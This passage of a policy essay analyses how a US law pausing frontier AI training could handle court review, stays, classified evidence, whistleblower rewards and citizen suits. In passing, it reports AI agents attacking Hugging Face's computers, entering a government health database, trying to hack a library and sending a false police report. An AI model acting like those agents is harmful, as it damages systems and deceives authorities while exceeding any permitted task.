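| May 7 | TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, file their challenge in the D.C. Circuit |
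| September 16 | A panel of three judges hears the case |
| December 6 | The panel upholds the law |
| December 13 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the law during an appeal |
| December 18 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| January 10, 2025 | The Supreme Court hears arguments |
| January 17 | The Supreme Court unanimously upholds the law |
| January 19 | The law takes effect |

The courts took 255 days from the first filing to the final ruling and never suspended the law. The exclusive jurisdiction clause prevented parallel cases in other courts, and the 270-day wait meant the judges did not have to decide anything in the first week. If a pause on AI training began immediately, as Stan reports it would under S. 5493, judges would not have that time. The D.C. Circuit would probably receive a request to suspend the pause within days.

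An AI case could also be harder to decide. The TikTok judges mostly had to apply the First Amendment to facts in the public record, but a case about a stop order might depend on whether a test measured what the agency claimed it measured.

Even if the courts uphold a law, the executive branch might not enforce it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times.

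### Limits on suspending an order

A court deciding whether to suspend an agency's order (grant a "stay") normally considers four things: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether the challenger would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would hurt others, and whether it would serve the public interest. Judges can weigh these as they see fit, and some would give more weight to the certain cost of an idle data center than to a predicted danger.

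Congress could forbid stays altogether, as it did for wartime price controls in 1942. But then a company would have to wait for the final ruling even if the order against it was obviously mistaken, and courts might find that this violates due process. A better model is the surface mining law, which lets a court suspend an order to stop mining only if the operator is substantially likely to win and the suspension would not endanger public health or safety. The operator can still get quick relief from a mistaken order, but a large financial loss alone does not justify a suspension.

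### The agency's record

Courts normally judge a decision on the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time. This makes cases faster because neither side calls witnesses or demands the other's emails. It also suits appeals courts, which have no easy way to hear testimony.

When the agency issues an order overnight, the record might contain only a test score and a few pages of network logs. The statute could give the agency three days to complete the record with evidence it already had when it acted. If the agency could also add evidence it discovered later, officials could order a stop on a hunch and look for reasons afterward.

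When courts look only at the agency's record, it is harder to expose an order that officials issued to punish a company. Courts will look beyond the record if a challenger has strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, after evidence from outside the record suggested it was a pretext. The AI statute should expressly preserve this exception for bad faith. A company in Anthropic's position in June could then try to show that officials had ignored the same weakness in its rivals' models.

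### Classified evidence

Some evidence about a model will be secret, such as its answers to questions about bomb design or an intelligence report that a foreign government has stolen the model's weights. Under the foreign investment statute, the government submits classified information to the court "ex parte and in camera", meaning the judges read it in private and the company does not see it.

This procedure protects secrets, but judges hear only the government's account of them. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decisions, but the D.C. Circuit heard Ralls's due process claim. It ruled in 2014 that the government had violated due process by taking the company's property without showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it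 respond. The court did not require the government to disclose anything classified.

In the TikTok case, the government also submitted classified evidence, but the Supreme Court relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered evidence the companies could not see.

An AI statute could require an unclassified summary in every case and let the company's lawyers see the secret evidence if they have security clearances. Federal courts have used cleared lawyers in Guantánamo detainees' cases. Giving cleared lawyers access is more important when the evidence is technical, because a judge reading a secret test report alone may not notice that the test was badly designed. The lawyers would also need a cleared expert. The agency should process clearances in advance for every license holder so that nobody has to wait for one during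 an emergency.

### Permits to publish weights

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the 2024 model act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Mowshowitz, who quoted the comment, replied that such critics object to so many bills that their warnings carry little information.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a law that requires a permit to release a model, even if the courts treat models as a form of speech, because a permit system includes procedural safeguards. They consider this an administrative prior restraint. In their view, classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

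One of those safeguards is quick access to a court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law partly because it did not ensure a prompt court decision. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, later challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the rules did not let a court review a refusal. As Mark and Scher point out, the panel's decision is not binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

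Congress can reduce the risk by requiring the D.C. Circuit to prioritize any case about a refusal to let a developer publish weights. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to specify when a developer gains the right to develop a model. The statute could state that only a granted permit creates that right. A developer whose permit the agency revoked would then have a much stronger due process claim than one still waiting for an answer.

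### A developer that ignored the order

A preclusion clause would require a developer to challenge an agency order by a deadline or lose its objections. Without one, a developer ordered to stop training could skip the appeal, finish the run, and argue at trial that the order was unlawful. If judges accepted that argument, developers would have a reason to ignore orders they dislike. Under section 307(b) of the Clean Air Act, for example, a decision that someone could have challenged within the deadline "shall not be subject to judicial review in civil or criminal proceedings for enforcement."

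The leading case on whether Congress can bar defendants from challenging a rule's validity at their criminal trial is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, was convicted of selling beef above the wartime price limit. The price control law gave people 60 days to object to a limit before the price administrator, whose decision they could then challenge in a special court. It barred other courts from considering whether the limit was valid. Yakus had not objected in time. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three because he had been given an adequate chance to object. The dissenters thought a court should not have to convict someone without being able to consider whether the rule was lawful.

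Later rulings limit how far Congress can rely on *Yakus*. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use an earlier deportation order to convict people of illegally reentering the country if the original proceedings had effectively denied them review by a court. A law with a preclusion clause therefore needs to give people a real opportunity to appeal the agency's decisions.

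*Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a CIA employee fired after he told the agency he was gay. The law let the CIA's director dismiss any employee whenever the director thought it advisable, so the Supreme Court held that judges could not review such a decision under the APA. But it let the employee pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar such claims.

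In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), Axon, a maker of police body cameras, argued that the Federal Trade Commission's structure was unconstitutional. By law, challenges to the commission's orders go to an appeals court after the commission's proceedings end. The Supreme Court let Axon sue in a district court before then, because a later ruling could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding.

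In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a district court in an enforcement case must decide for itself whether the agency read the law correctly, unless a statute clearly says otherwise. The Court gave the Clean Air Act as an example of a statute that does. The case arose from unwanted fax advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission had decided that the law on junk faxes does not cover faxes received through an online service. Nobody had overturned that decision under the Hobbs Act, and the lower courts had considered themselves bound by it.

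| Case | What it means for a developer that ignored a stop order |
|---|---|
| *Yakus* | With a clear preclusion clause, the developer cannot argue that the order was wrong if it had a fair chance to appeal |
| *Webster* | It could still raise constitutional objections, unless the clause clearly required it to raise those earlier too |
| *Axon* | It might have been able to attack the agency's structure in a district court at once, but that did not entitle it to disobey |
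| *McLaughlin* | Without a clear clause, it can argue that the agency misread the statute |

*McLaughlin* involved a general ruling about what a statute means. The government could argue that an order is different when it is served on one company that had its own right to appeal. Congress should settle the matter in the licensing law instead of relying on that argument.

The agency can get more protection by asking a judge to enforce its order. Someone who disobeys a judge's injunction generally can't defend the violation by arguing that the injunction was invalid. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court applied this rule to Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers who marched despite a state court's order. For a training run that could finish in days, the agency should issue its own order first and seek the injunction the same day.

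### What the AI bills provide

The 2024 model act's appeals board would delay a lawsuit over a refused permit, but a judge would get a fuller record.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a pending House bill, would let a company ask the D.C. Circuit within 60 days to review an emergency order. That court usually dismisses a petition as premature while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending, so a company that first asks the department to reconsider may have to wait up to five days before going to court. Only challenges to emergency orders would go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so lawsuits over the department's rules would still start in district court. The bill has no special rules for stays or classified evidence.

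The bill also does not bar a defendant from contesting an order later. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a company could refuse to shut down its model and then argue that the law did not cover the attack because it was part of "structured testing". Under *McLaughlin*, it could probably make that argument. Even the bill's largest daily fine might not deter a company that expected to gain billions from the model.

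The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed review provisions. Only the federal district court in Washington could review or block an emergency order, and it would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The company could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order. A judge could suspend a final order only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which seems to rule out a stay based on the company's likelihood of winning. The validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in an action to enforce it.

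The bill is much harsher on companies that receive a provisional order. No court could review the order until the Secretary issued a final one, and if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it. A company that disobeyed it could still face fines of up to $450 million, and its executives could face up to 10 years in prison. The government would have a weaker case than it had in *Yakus*, because the company would have had a hearing before the Secretary but no way to challenge the order in court.

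The bill makes an exception for claims that its emergency powers, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violate the Constitution. This exception is largely consistent with *Axon*, but it has two flaws. It preserves the jurisdiction of any federal court, so a developer could argue that it may bring such a claim and seek an injunction in its home district. It also doesn't clearly cover a company that accepts the law as valid but claims that a particular order violated its rights, as Ralls did.

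An emergency order also binds anyone, such as a cloud provider, who knows about it and helps the developer break it. But only the developer can ask for the hearing, so a preclusion clause should apply only to those who could have challenged the order themselves.

Public accounts of S. 5493, such as the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* and the article in Reason, focus on parts of the bill other than judicial review. If the bill has no review clause, the APA and its six-year limit would apply to most of the department's decisions. Developers could then also challenge the ban itself in district courts across the country.

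### A draft clause and two tests

A clause for a superintelligence statute might read:

> (a) A person may challenge this Act or a decision under it, including on constitutional grounds, only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The deadline is 165 days after enactment for a challenge to the Act, 60 days after publication for a rule, and 30 days after receipt for any other decision. (b) A challenge does not suspend a decision. The court may suspend an order to stop training only if the challenger is likely to succeed and the suspension would not let a system gain a prohibited capacity or escape control. The court shall rule on a suspension request within 7 days. (c) The court shall decide on the agency's record unless the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. It may consider classified evidence if the challenger receives an unclassified summary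 and the challenger's lawyers with security clearances may see the evidence. (d) A person who received an order and could have challenged it under this section may not contest its validity in a civil or criminal case for violating it.

An inspector might confuse two models and wrongly stop the 50,000-chip run because of a score that belongs to another company's system. If the developer goes to court two days later and the court rules within seven more, the run is idle for up to nine days, which costs up to $21.6 million at $2.4 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer might wait 45 days before a court could hear an ordinary claim, which would cost $108 million.

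However, the developer could lose even this simple case if the agency left the correct score out of the record. Paragraph (c) therefore needs another sentence that puts everything the developer sent the agency into the record. The developer would also have a harder time if its model scored just below the limit. The court might think the developer was likely to win but still refuse to let training resume, in case the agency was right. The developer would then depend on a quick final ruling and on compensation. Congress can tell judges to hurry but has little power to make them meet a deadline.

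A developer with 19 days of training left might try to delay the order until it finishes its model. If it sues in its home district, that court has to dismiss the case. If it waits until the 30th day to sue in the right court, its chips stay idle in the meantime. If it ignores the order and finishes the run, it can't argue at trial that the order was wrong. It may try to raise a structural claim like Axon's in a district court, but paragraph (a) expressly covers constitutional claims and gives the developer a court that can hear them at once, which Axon did not have.

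A developer appealing an order to destroy a model would still benefit from delay, because the weights have to be preserved until the case ends. The agency should hold them under the two-key arrangement until then, so that the developer cannot use or copy them.

Paragraph (d) could be unfair to companies that did not exist when the agency published a rule. Justice Lewis Powell raised a similar concern about the Clean Air Act in *Adamo Wrecking v. United States* (1978), doubting that small contractors around the country would see a notice in the Federal Register in time to challenge the rule. The draft therefore bars late challenges only to orders that a person actually received. A new company could still contest an old rule if the agency charged it with breaking that rule. The company could also ask the agency to change the rule, and appeal if the agency refused.

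## Whistleblower rewards and citizen suits

Court review helps only after the agency has made a decision that someone can challenge. If a company trains a forbidden model in secret, the agency may never learn of it, and the few people running the tests may be the only witnesses. A statute can encourage them to come forward by protecting and paying them. It can also let private people sue, in case an administration knows about a violation and does nothing. Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, so nobody else could go to court when President Trump suspended it.

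### Protection from retaliation

A law against retaliation tries to keep whistleblowers from being worse off for speaking up, while a reward makes them better off. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI workers from retaliation but not reward them. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill (S. 1792) in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting a worker for reporting a danger or a violation of federal law involving AI. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the worker would need only to act in good faith, not to prove that anyone broke the law.

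The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) mainly object to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which they say discourage disclosures to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Under the bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

California already has a narrower law. SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI act, took effect in January 2026.

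| | S. 1792 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Violations of federal law involving AI, poor responses to a "substantial and specific danger", and flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
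| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues who can act |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders and attorney's fees |
| Status | In a Senate committee | In force |

S. 1792 would protect a technician at a cloud company who reports an unlicensed run, but SB 53's special rules would not, because the technician does not work for the developer. California's general whistleblower law covers most employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but not those who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports.

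The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act also forbids retaliation, but nobody has introduced it in Congress. S. 1792 had not moved since its referral to committee when Legisletter last updated its *S. 1792* page in June 2026, and the bill will lapse on January 3.

The bill's remedies may come too late for some workers. A fired worker would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if the department had not decided within 180 days. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave the country. The bill also doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes unvested shares, which can be worth more than a researcher's salary. A superintelligence statute should include unvested shares in back pay and let the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement within days.

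### What the laws would have done for three OpenAI researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing materials.

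OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In the coverage that Bot Mutiny reviewed for *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI had not identified the information or the recipient.

Even if the researchers' account is right, neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 would clearly have protected them, because neither lists outside evaluators among the people a worker may tell. S. 1792 does cover reports to anyone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. A lawyer could argue that METR's staff qualified while investigating at OpenAI's invitation, but the argument is weaker for an evaluator whose value depends on its independence from the company.

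Whether S. 1792 would protect the messages depends on their content as well as their recipient. The bill covers information about a violation, a security flaw or a badly handled danger, so an ordinary exchange about monitoring methods would not qualify. If a message did qualify, the researchers would only have to show that it contributed to their firing. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

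The researchers sent their open letter after they lost their jobs, so it cannot have caused the firings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the recipients as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. S. 1792 covers former employees, so it might protect the researchers from later blacklisting for sending the letter, but probably not for its publication on X.

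A licensing law can easily close this gap. If a license requires an outside evaluator, the statute should protect anyone who gives that evaluator relevant information. A company could still punish an employee who sent the evaluator model weights or a customer's data without permission.

### How the securities reward program works

The best-known federal reward program pays people who report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis.

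1. The whistleblower volunteers original information. A person who wants to stay anonymous must act through a lawyer, and must tell the SEC who they are before collecting any money.
2. The SEC brings a case that leads to more than $1 million in monetary sanctions.
3. The SEC posts a notice of the result, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award.
4. The SEC sets the award at 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Important information and continued help raise the percentage, while unreasonable delay or taking part in the violation lowers it.
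5. The SEC pays from a fund that violators' penalties finance.

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards totaling more than $158 million in the year that ended in September 2026, an average of about $2.4 million each, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The year before, it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people.

The program depends on the agency's willingness to use it. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter. Enforcement actions fell to 348 over the full year, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). If an AI agency stopped bringing cases, its whistleblowers would earn nothing, however good their evidence.

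The best-known evidence that rewards work comes from a study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of large American corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they could often earn a share of the money recovered for the government, but only 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. A 2024 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that money encourages people to report, according to Whistleblowers Blog. In the fraud study, 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said that they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

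The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would extend whistleblower rewards to AI hardware. It would pay people who report violations of chip export controls 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. Rewards suit smuggling cases because the fines may be large and informants usually don't have to stop anything within days.

### A reward under a $20 million daily fine

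If an AI statute copied the SEC's award percentages and fined companies $20 million per day of unlicensed training, an engineer's award for reporting the 69-day run from the earlier example would depend on when the run stopped.

| Outcome | Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency stops the run before it starts | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agency stops it after 1 day | $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
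| The agency stops it after 10 days | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| The company finishes the run | $1.38 billion | $138 million | $414 million |
| The company finishes, and a court dissolves it with nothing left to pay the fine | None | Nothing | Nothing |

An immediate report would be the most useful but would earn the engineer the least, because each day of waiting would add $2 million to $6 million to the award. The SEC can reduce awards for delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025, but an engineer could plausibly explain a two-week wait as time spent checking the evidence.

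Dissolving a company could also leave a whistleblower without a reward. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who substantially helped an investigation and earned an award but received no money, because the SEC had collected none. An AI engineer could lose even more, since dissolution would also make the engineer's shares in the company worthless. And because the company could insist on a jury trial before paying any fine, even a successful report might earn nothing for years.

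A fixed reward avoids most of this. The clause might read:

> The first person to give the agency original information that leads it to stop an unlicensed run or secure a prohibited system shall receive $20 million, whether or not the agency collects a fine. The reward falls by half for each full week between the day the person learned of the violation and the day of the report. The agency shall pay within 90 days of confirming the violation. A person who planned or ordered the violation may not receive a reward.

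An engineer who reported after two days would receive $20 million, and one who waited 16 days would receive $5 million. Under the percentage system, the same two-week delay would have increased the reward by between $28 million and $84 million. Congress would have to put money into the fund at the start, because an agency that stops violations early will collect few fines. A hundred million dollars would cover five full rewards. The last sentence of the clause keeps executives from profiting by breaking the law and then reporting it, though an engineer who only followed orders could still collect a reward.

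### False reports and leaked secrets

Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from two people. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. An AI agency would probably receive fewer tips, because few people work on frontier training, but a large number of tips from the public could still make an important one hard to find. The agency could put tips from verified employees and contractors of license holders in a separate queue and read them the same day.

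A malicious tip could do more damage in AI than in finance if it stopped a large training run. A tip should therefore be enough to justify an inspection, but should justify a stop order only if it includes something the agency can check immediately, such as a signed test result.

Companies also have good reason to worry that whistleblowers will expose their trade secrets. Federal trade secrets law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect posting the secret online. An AI statute could keep the same limits and add one for weights, so that a whistleblower could tell the agency where a forbidden model is stored but could not copy its weights. The agency would need a secure way to receive reports about weapons or hacking, and staff with security clearances to read them.

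It is hard to keep a whistleblower anonymous when only three people saw a test score. The logs that would help prosecutors prove what executives knew would also help the company guess who the whistleblower was. The agency could protect the whistleblower's identity by making its follow-up look like a routine unannounced inspection.

### The Clean Air Act's citizen suits

A whistleblower can't help if the agency ignores the report. A federal court usually can't force the agency to act, because judges generally leave enforcement choices to the executive branch. To get around this, the Clean Air Act has let "any person" sue a polluter directly since 1970. Section 304 of the Act also allows suits against the Environmental Protection Agency, but only for failing to do something the law requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline.

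Before suing a polluter, a citizen must usually give the polluter, the agency and the state 60 days' notice. If the agency or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court, the citizen cannot start a separate suit but may join a case in federal court. The judge can order the polluter to comply and impose civil penalties, which generally go to the Treasury. The citizen gets no share but may recover lawyers' and experts' fees.

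The notice period would make such suits almost useless against a training run. If a citizen discovered the 69-day run on day 10 and gave notice at once, the suit could not begin until day 70, a day after training ended. The Clean Air Act waives the wait for some violations involving hazardous pollutants. An AI statute should likewise allow a suit 48 hours after notice when a company is training without a license or defying a stop order.

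The government's priority is also easy to abuse. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case, settle it for a small fine and so block the citizens' suit. To prevent this, Congress could let a private suit continue unless the government had asked a judge to halt the run.

### Fear of a future catastrophe

Congress can authorize "any person" to sue, but the Constitution limits who can sue in federal court. Plaintiffs must have standing, which means showing that the defendant has caused or is about to cause them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Three Supreme Court cases show how hard it would be for someone who fears superintelligence to prove standing.

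In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups challenged a rule that they said would let American-funded projects abroad harm endangered animals. Two members had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals' habitats and hoped to return "some day." The Supreme Court held that such indefinite plans did not make their injury imminent. It added that Congress cannot create standing to sue by giving everyone a right to have the government follow the law.

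The Supreme Court took a broader view of standing in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw's waste incinerator in South Carolina had exceeded its mercury limit hundreds of times. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the environment, but neighbors had stopped fishing and swimming in the river. The Court held that they had standing because their concerns were reasonable and had changed how they lived. It also held that civil penalties could help them by deterring further violations.

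In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses. The other 6,332 could not get damages because they had faced only a risk that somebody would see the error. The Court said people could still seek an injunction against a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

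A person who fears extinction could therefore ask a court to stop a run but not to award damages. A danger that everyone shares still counts if it is concrete. It would be harder to prove that the danger is imminent and that this particular run creates it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit found that a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000 was enough to bring a suit over an ozone-destroying pesticide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, which is 50,000 times as high. But scientists had data linking ultraviolet light to cancer, whereas Amodei's figure is a judgment about the whole future of AI. A court might well find it too speculative to connect to one company's training run.

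Other plaintiffs would have better claims. A company such as Hugging Face, whose computers AI agents have already attacked, could point to a past injury and a real chance of another. A state attorney general could sue to protect state systems. If the statute made developers publish their test results, a person who was denied them could rely on *FEC v. Akins* (1998), in which the Supreme Court treated the loss of information that a law makes public as a concrete injury. The court might order the company only to publish the results, but they could be enough to force the agency to act.

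### Suits on the government's behalf

Congress could avoid much of the standing problem by letting private people enforce the government's own claim. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government, allows such "qui tam" suits. A private person, called a relator, sues in the government's name and can keep up to 30 percent of the recovery. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that relators have standing because the law assigns them part of the government's claim for damages. This theory fits an AI fine less well, because a company that trains without a license hasn't taken the government's money.

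Defendants also argue that qui tam suits give private people a power that belongs to the president. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and threw out a Medicare fraud case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor. The judge reasoned that relators are federal officers, whom the president must appoint. On September 1, 2026, a unanimous Eleventh Circuit panel reversed that ruling. Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, wrote for the panel that relators do not hold a continuing position, since each one's role ends with a single case. Four other federal appeals courts had already reached the same result.

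The constitutional dispute continues. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the case went back to the trial judge to decide whether qui tam suits violate two other clauses, which vest executive power in the president and require the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, challengers argue that Congress revived these suits in 1986 because it did not trust the executive branch to enforce the law. Congress would have the same motive for including them in an AI statute, and after *Slaughter* the Supreme Court may be sympathetic to the argument.

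The government's control over whistleblower suits defeats their purpose if the administration opposes enforcement, even though that control is the usual defense of such suits. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and lost her job the day she reported problems to the Food and Drug Administration. The government at first declined to take over her suit, but later stepped in to end it, partly because it thought her claims conflicted with public health policy. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (Willett, 2026) upheld the dismissal of both the suit and her federal retaliation claim on November 13.

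An administration that wanted AI companies to develop AI faster could end a relator's suit in the same way. It could not simply dismiss a Clean Air Act citizen suit, because that claim belongs to the citizen. Citizen suits are therefore the better safeguard against officials failing to enforce a superintelligence law, although fewer people would have standing to bring them.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

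Four nonprofits have tried to stop frontier AI without a dedicated statute. On November 12, 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to back S. 5493 two months earlier.

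Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements and on recent incidents. It alleges that AI agents entered an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

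The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the challenged practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The federal standing cases do not bind a state court, but California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a medical association meet that test with the staff time it had spent countering an insurer's policy, which gives the four nonprofits a plausible route to standing.

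The nonprofits' larger difficulty is that no law makes superintelligence illegal. Hacking is a crime, and a judge could order a company to prevent more of it. But to freeze all new frontier models, the judge would have to decide which models count, how long the freeze lasts and what evidence would end it. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would force them to regulate a complex industry. With a statute like S. 5493, the nonprofits could point to a specific forbidden act, but the statute would also need a clause letting them sue.

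### Suits by competitors

Private suits can also pressure companies to develop AI faster. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September 2026, plaintiffs accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers. A licensing statute should state that obeying a pause or a stop order does not violate antitrust law, or companies could be sued for complying.

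A rival developer would often have the clearest standing to bring a citizen suit, because lost sales are a concrete injury. It would often also have the worst motive, since it might hope to delay a competitor's model or use the case to see confidential training records. Even if the accusation were false, a 14-day restraining order would cost the developer in the example $33.6 million in idle chips.

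Congress could bar license holders from bringing citizen suits but still let them report violations to the agency. That would exclude some well-informed plaintiffs, since license holders understand the technology better than most nonprofits do. A milder rule would let license holders sue but make them post a bond for the full cost of any halt they request. Nonprofits could post a token amount, as federal judges often allow in environmental cases, unless a competitor was paying for the suit. That exception would require the statute to make plaintiffs disclose who was funding them.

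## When the pause would end, how the ban could be lifted, and what happens to state law

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said on September 3 that S. 5493 would "permanently ban" superintelligence but "temporarily pause" advanced AI development. The ban has no end date, and the end of the pause depends on a department that does not exist yet.

### What ends the pause

Before the pause could end, the department would need the full staff and clear rules that Stan describes and, under Sanders and Casar's summary, a process for reviewing models. Because someone has to decide when the rules are clear enough, the statute should require the secretary to publish a dated certification listing the rules in force, and let anyone affected by the certification challenge it in the D.C. Circuit.

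The department might never open. In 2010 Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a 15-member body meant to restrain Medicare spending. No president ever nominated a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. A president who wanted to keep AI companies paused could likewise decline to nominate a secretary, or a hostile Senate could refuse to confirm one. Courts can't force a president to choose a secretary, although they can order an agency to issue an overdue rule.

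Even so, Congress would have a good reason to tie the end of the pause to the department, because a president who wants AI to advance would then have to build the regulator first or openly refuse to enforce the law. If the pause ended on a fixed date, the same president could leave the department unstaffed and wait. Congress could keep the link and still limit the harm from neglect, for example by letting the Commerce Department's testing center grant permits one at a time, under minimum standards written into the statute, if no rules were in force after two years.

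A court might also strike down the rules after the pause had ended. If the pause then resumed automatically, every company would have to stop training because of one defective rule, but if it did not, companies could train without any rule. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit threw out a federal rule on power plant pollution, then reinstated it five months later so that its limits would apply until the Environmental Protection Agency replaced it. An AI statute could similarly keep existing permits in force on their original conditions and bar the agency from granting new ones until it had replaced the rule.

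A long pause would also lose force unless the agency could lower its compute threshold as training methods improved.

### What existing models could do in the meantime

Roll Call and Cappelletti describe a pause on development, so a company could apparently keep selling a model it had already finished. But Reason reports that the precursor ban also covers possession, so it would apply to that model during the pause and after it. If courts read the precursor traits literally, the length of the pause would hardly matter.

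If Congress narrows the traits, the pause will need its own rules for models already in use. Suppose a company learns that its model gives users working instructions for making a pathogen. Fixing the problem may take more training, which a strict pause would forbid, leaving the dangerous version in service. A transitional clause might read:

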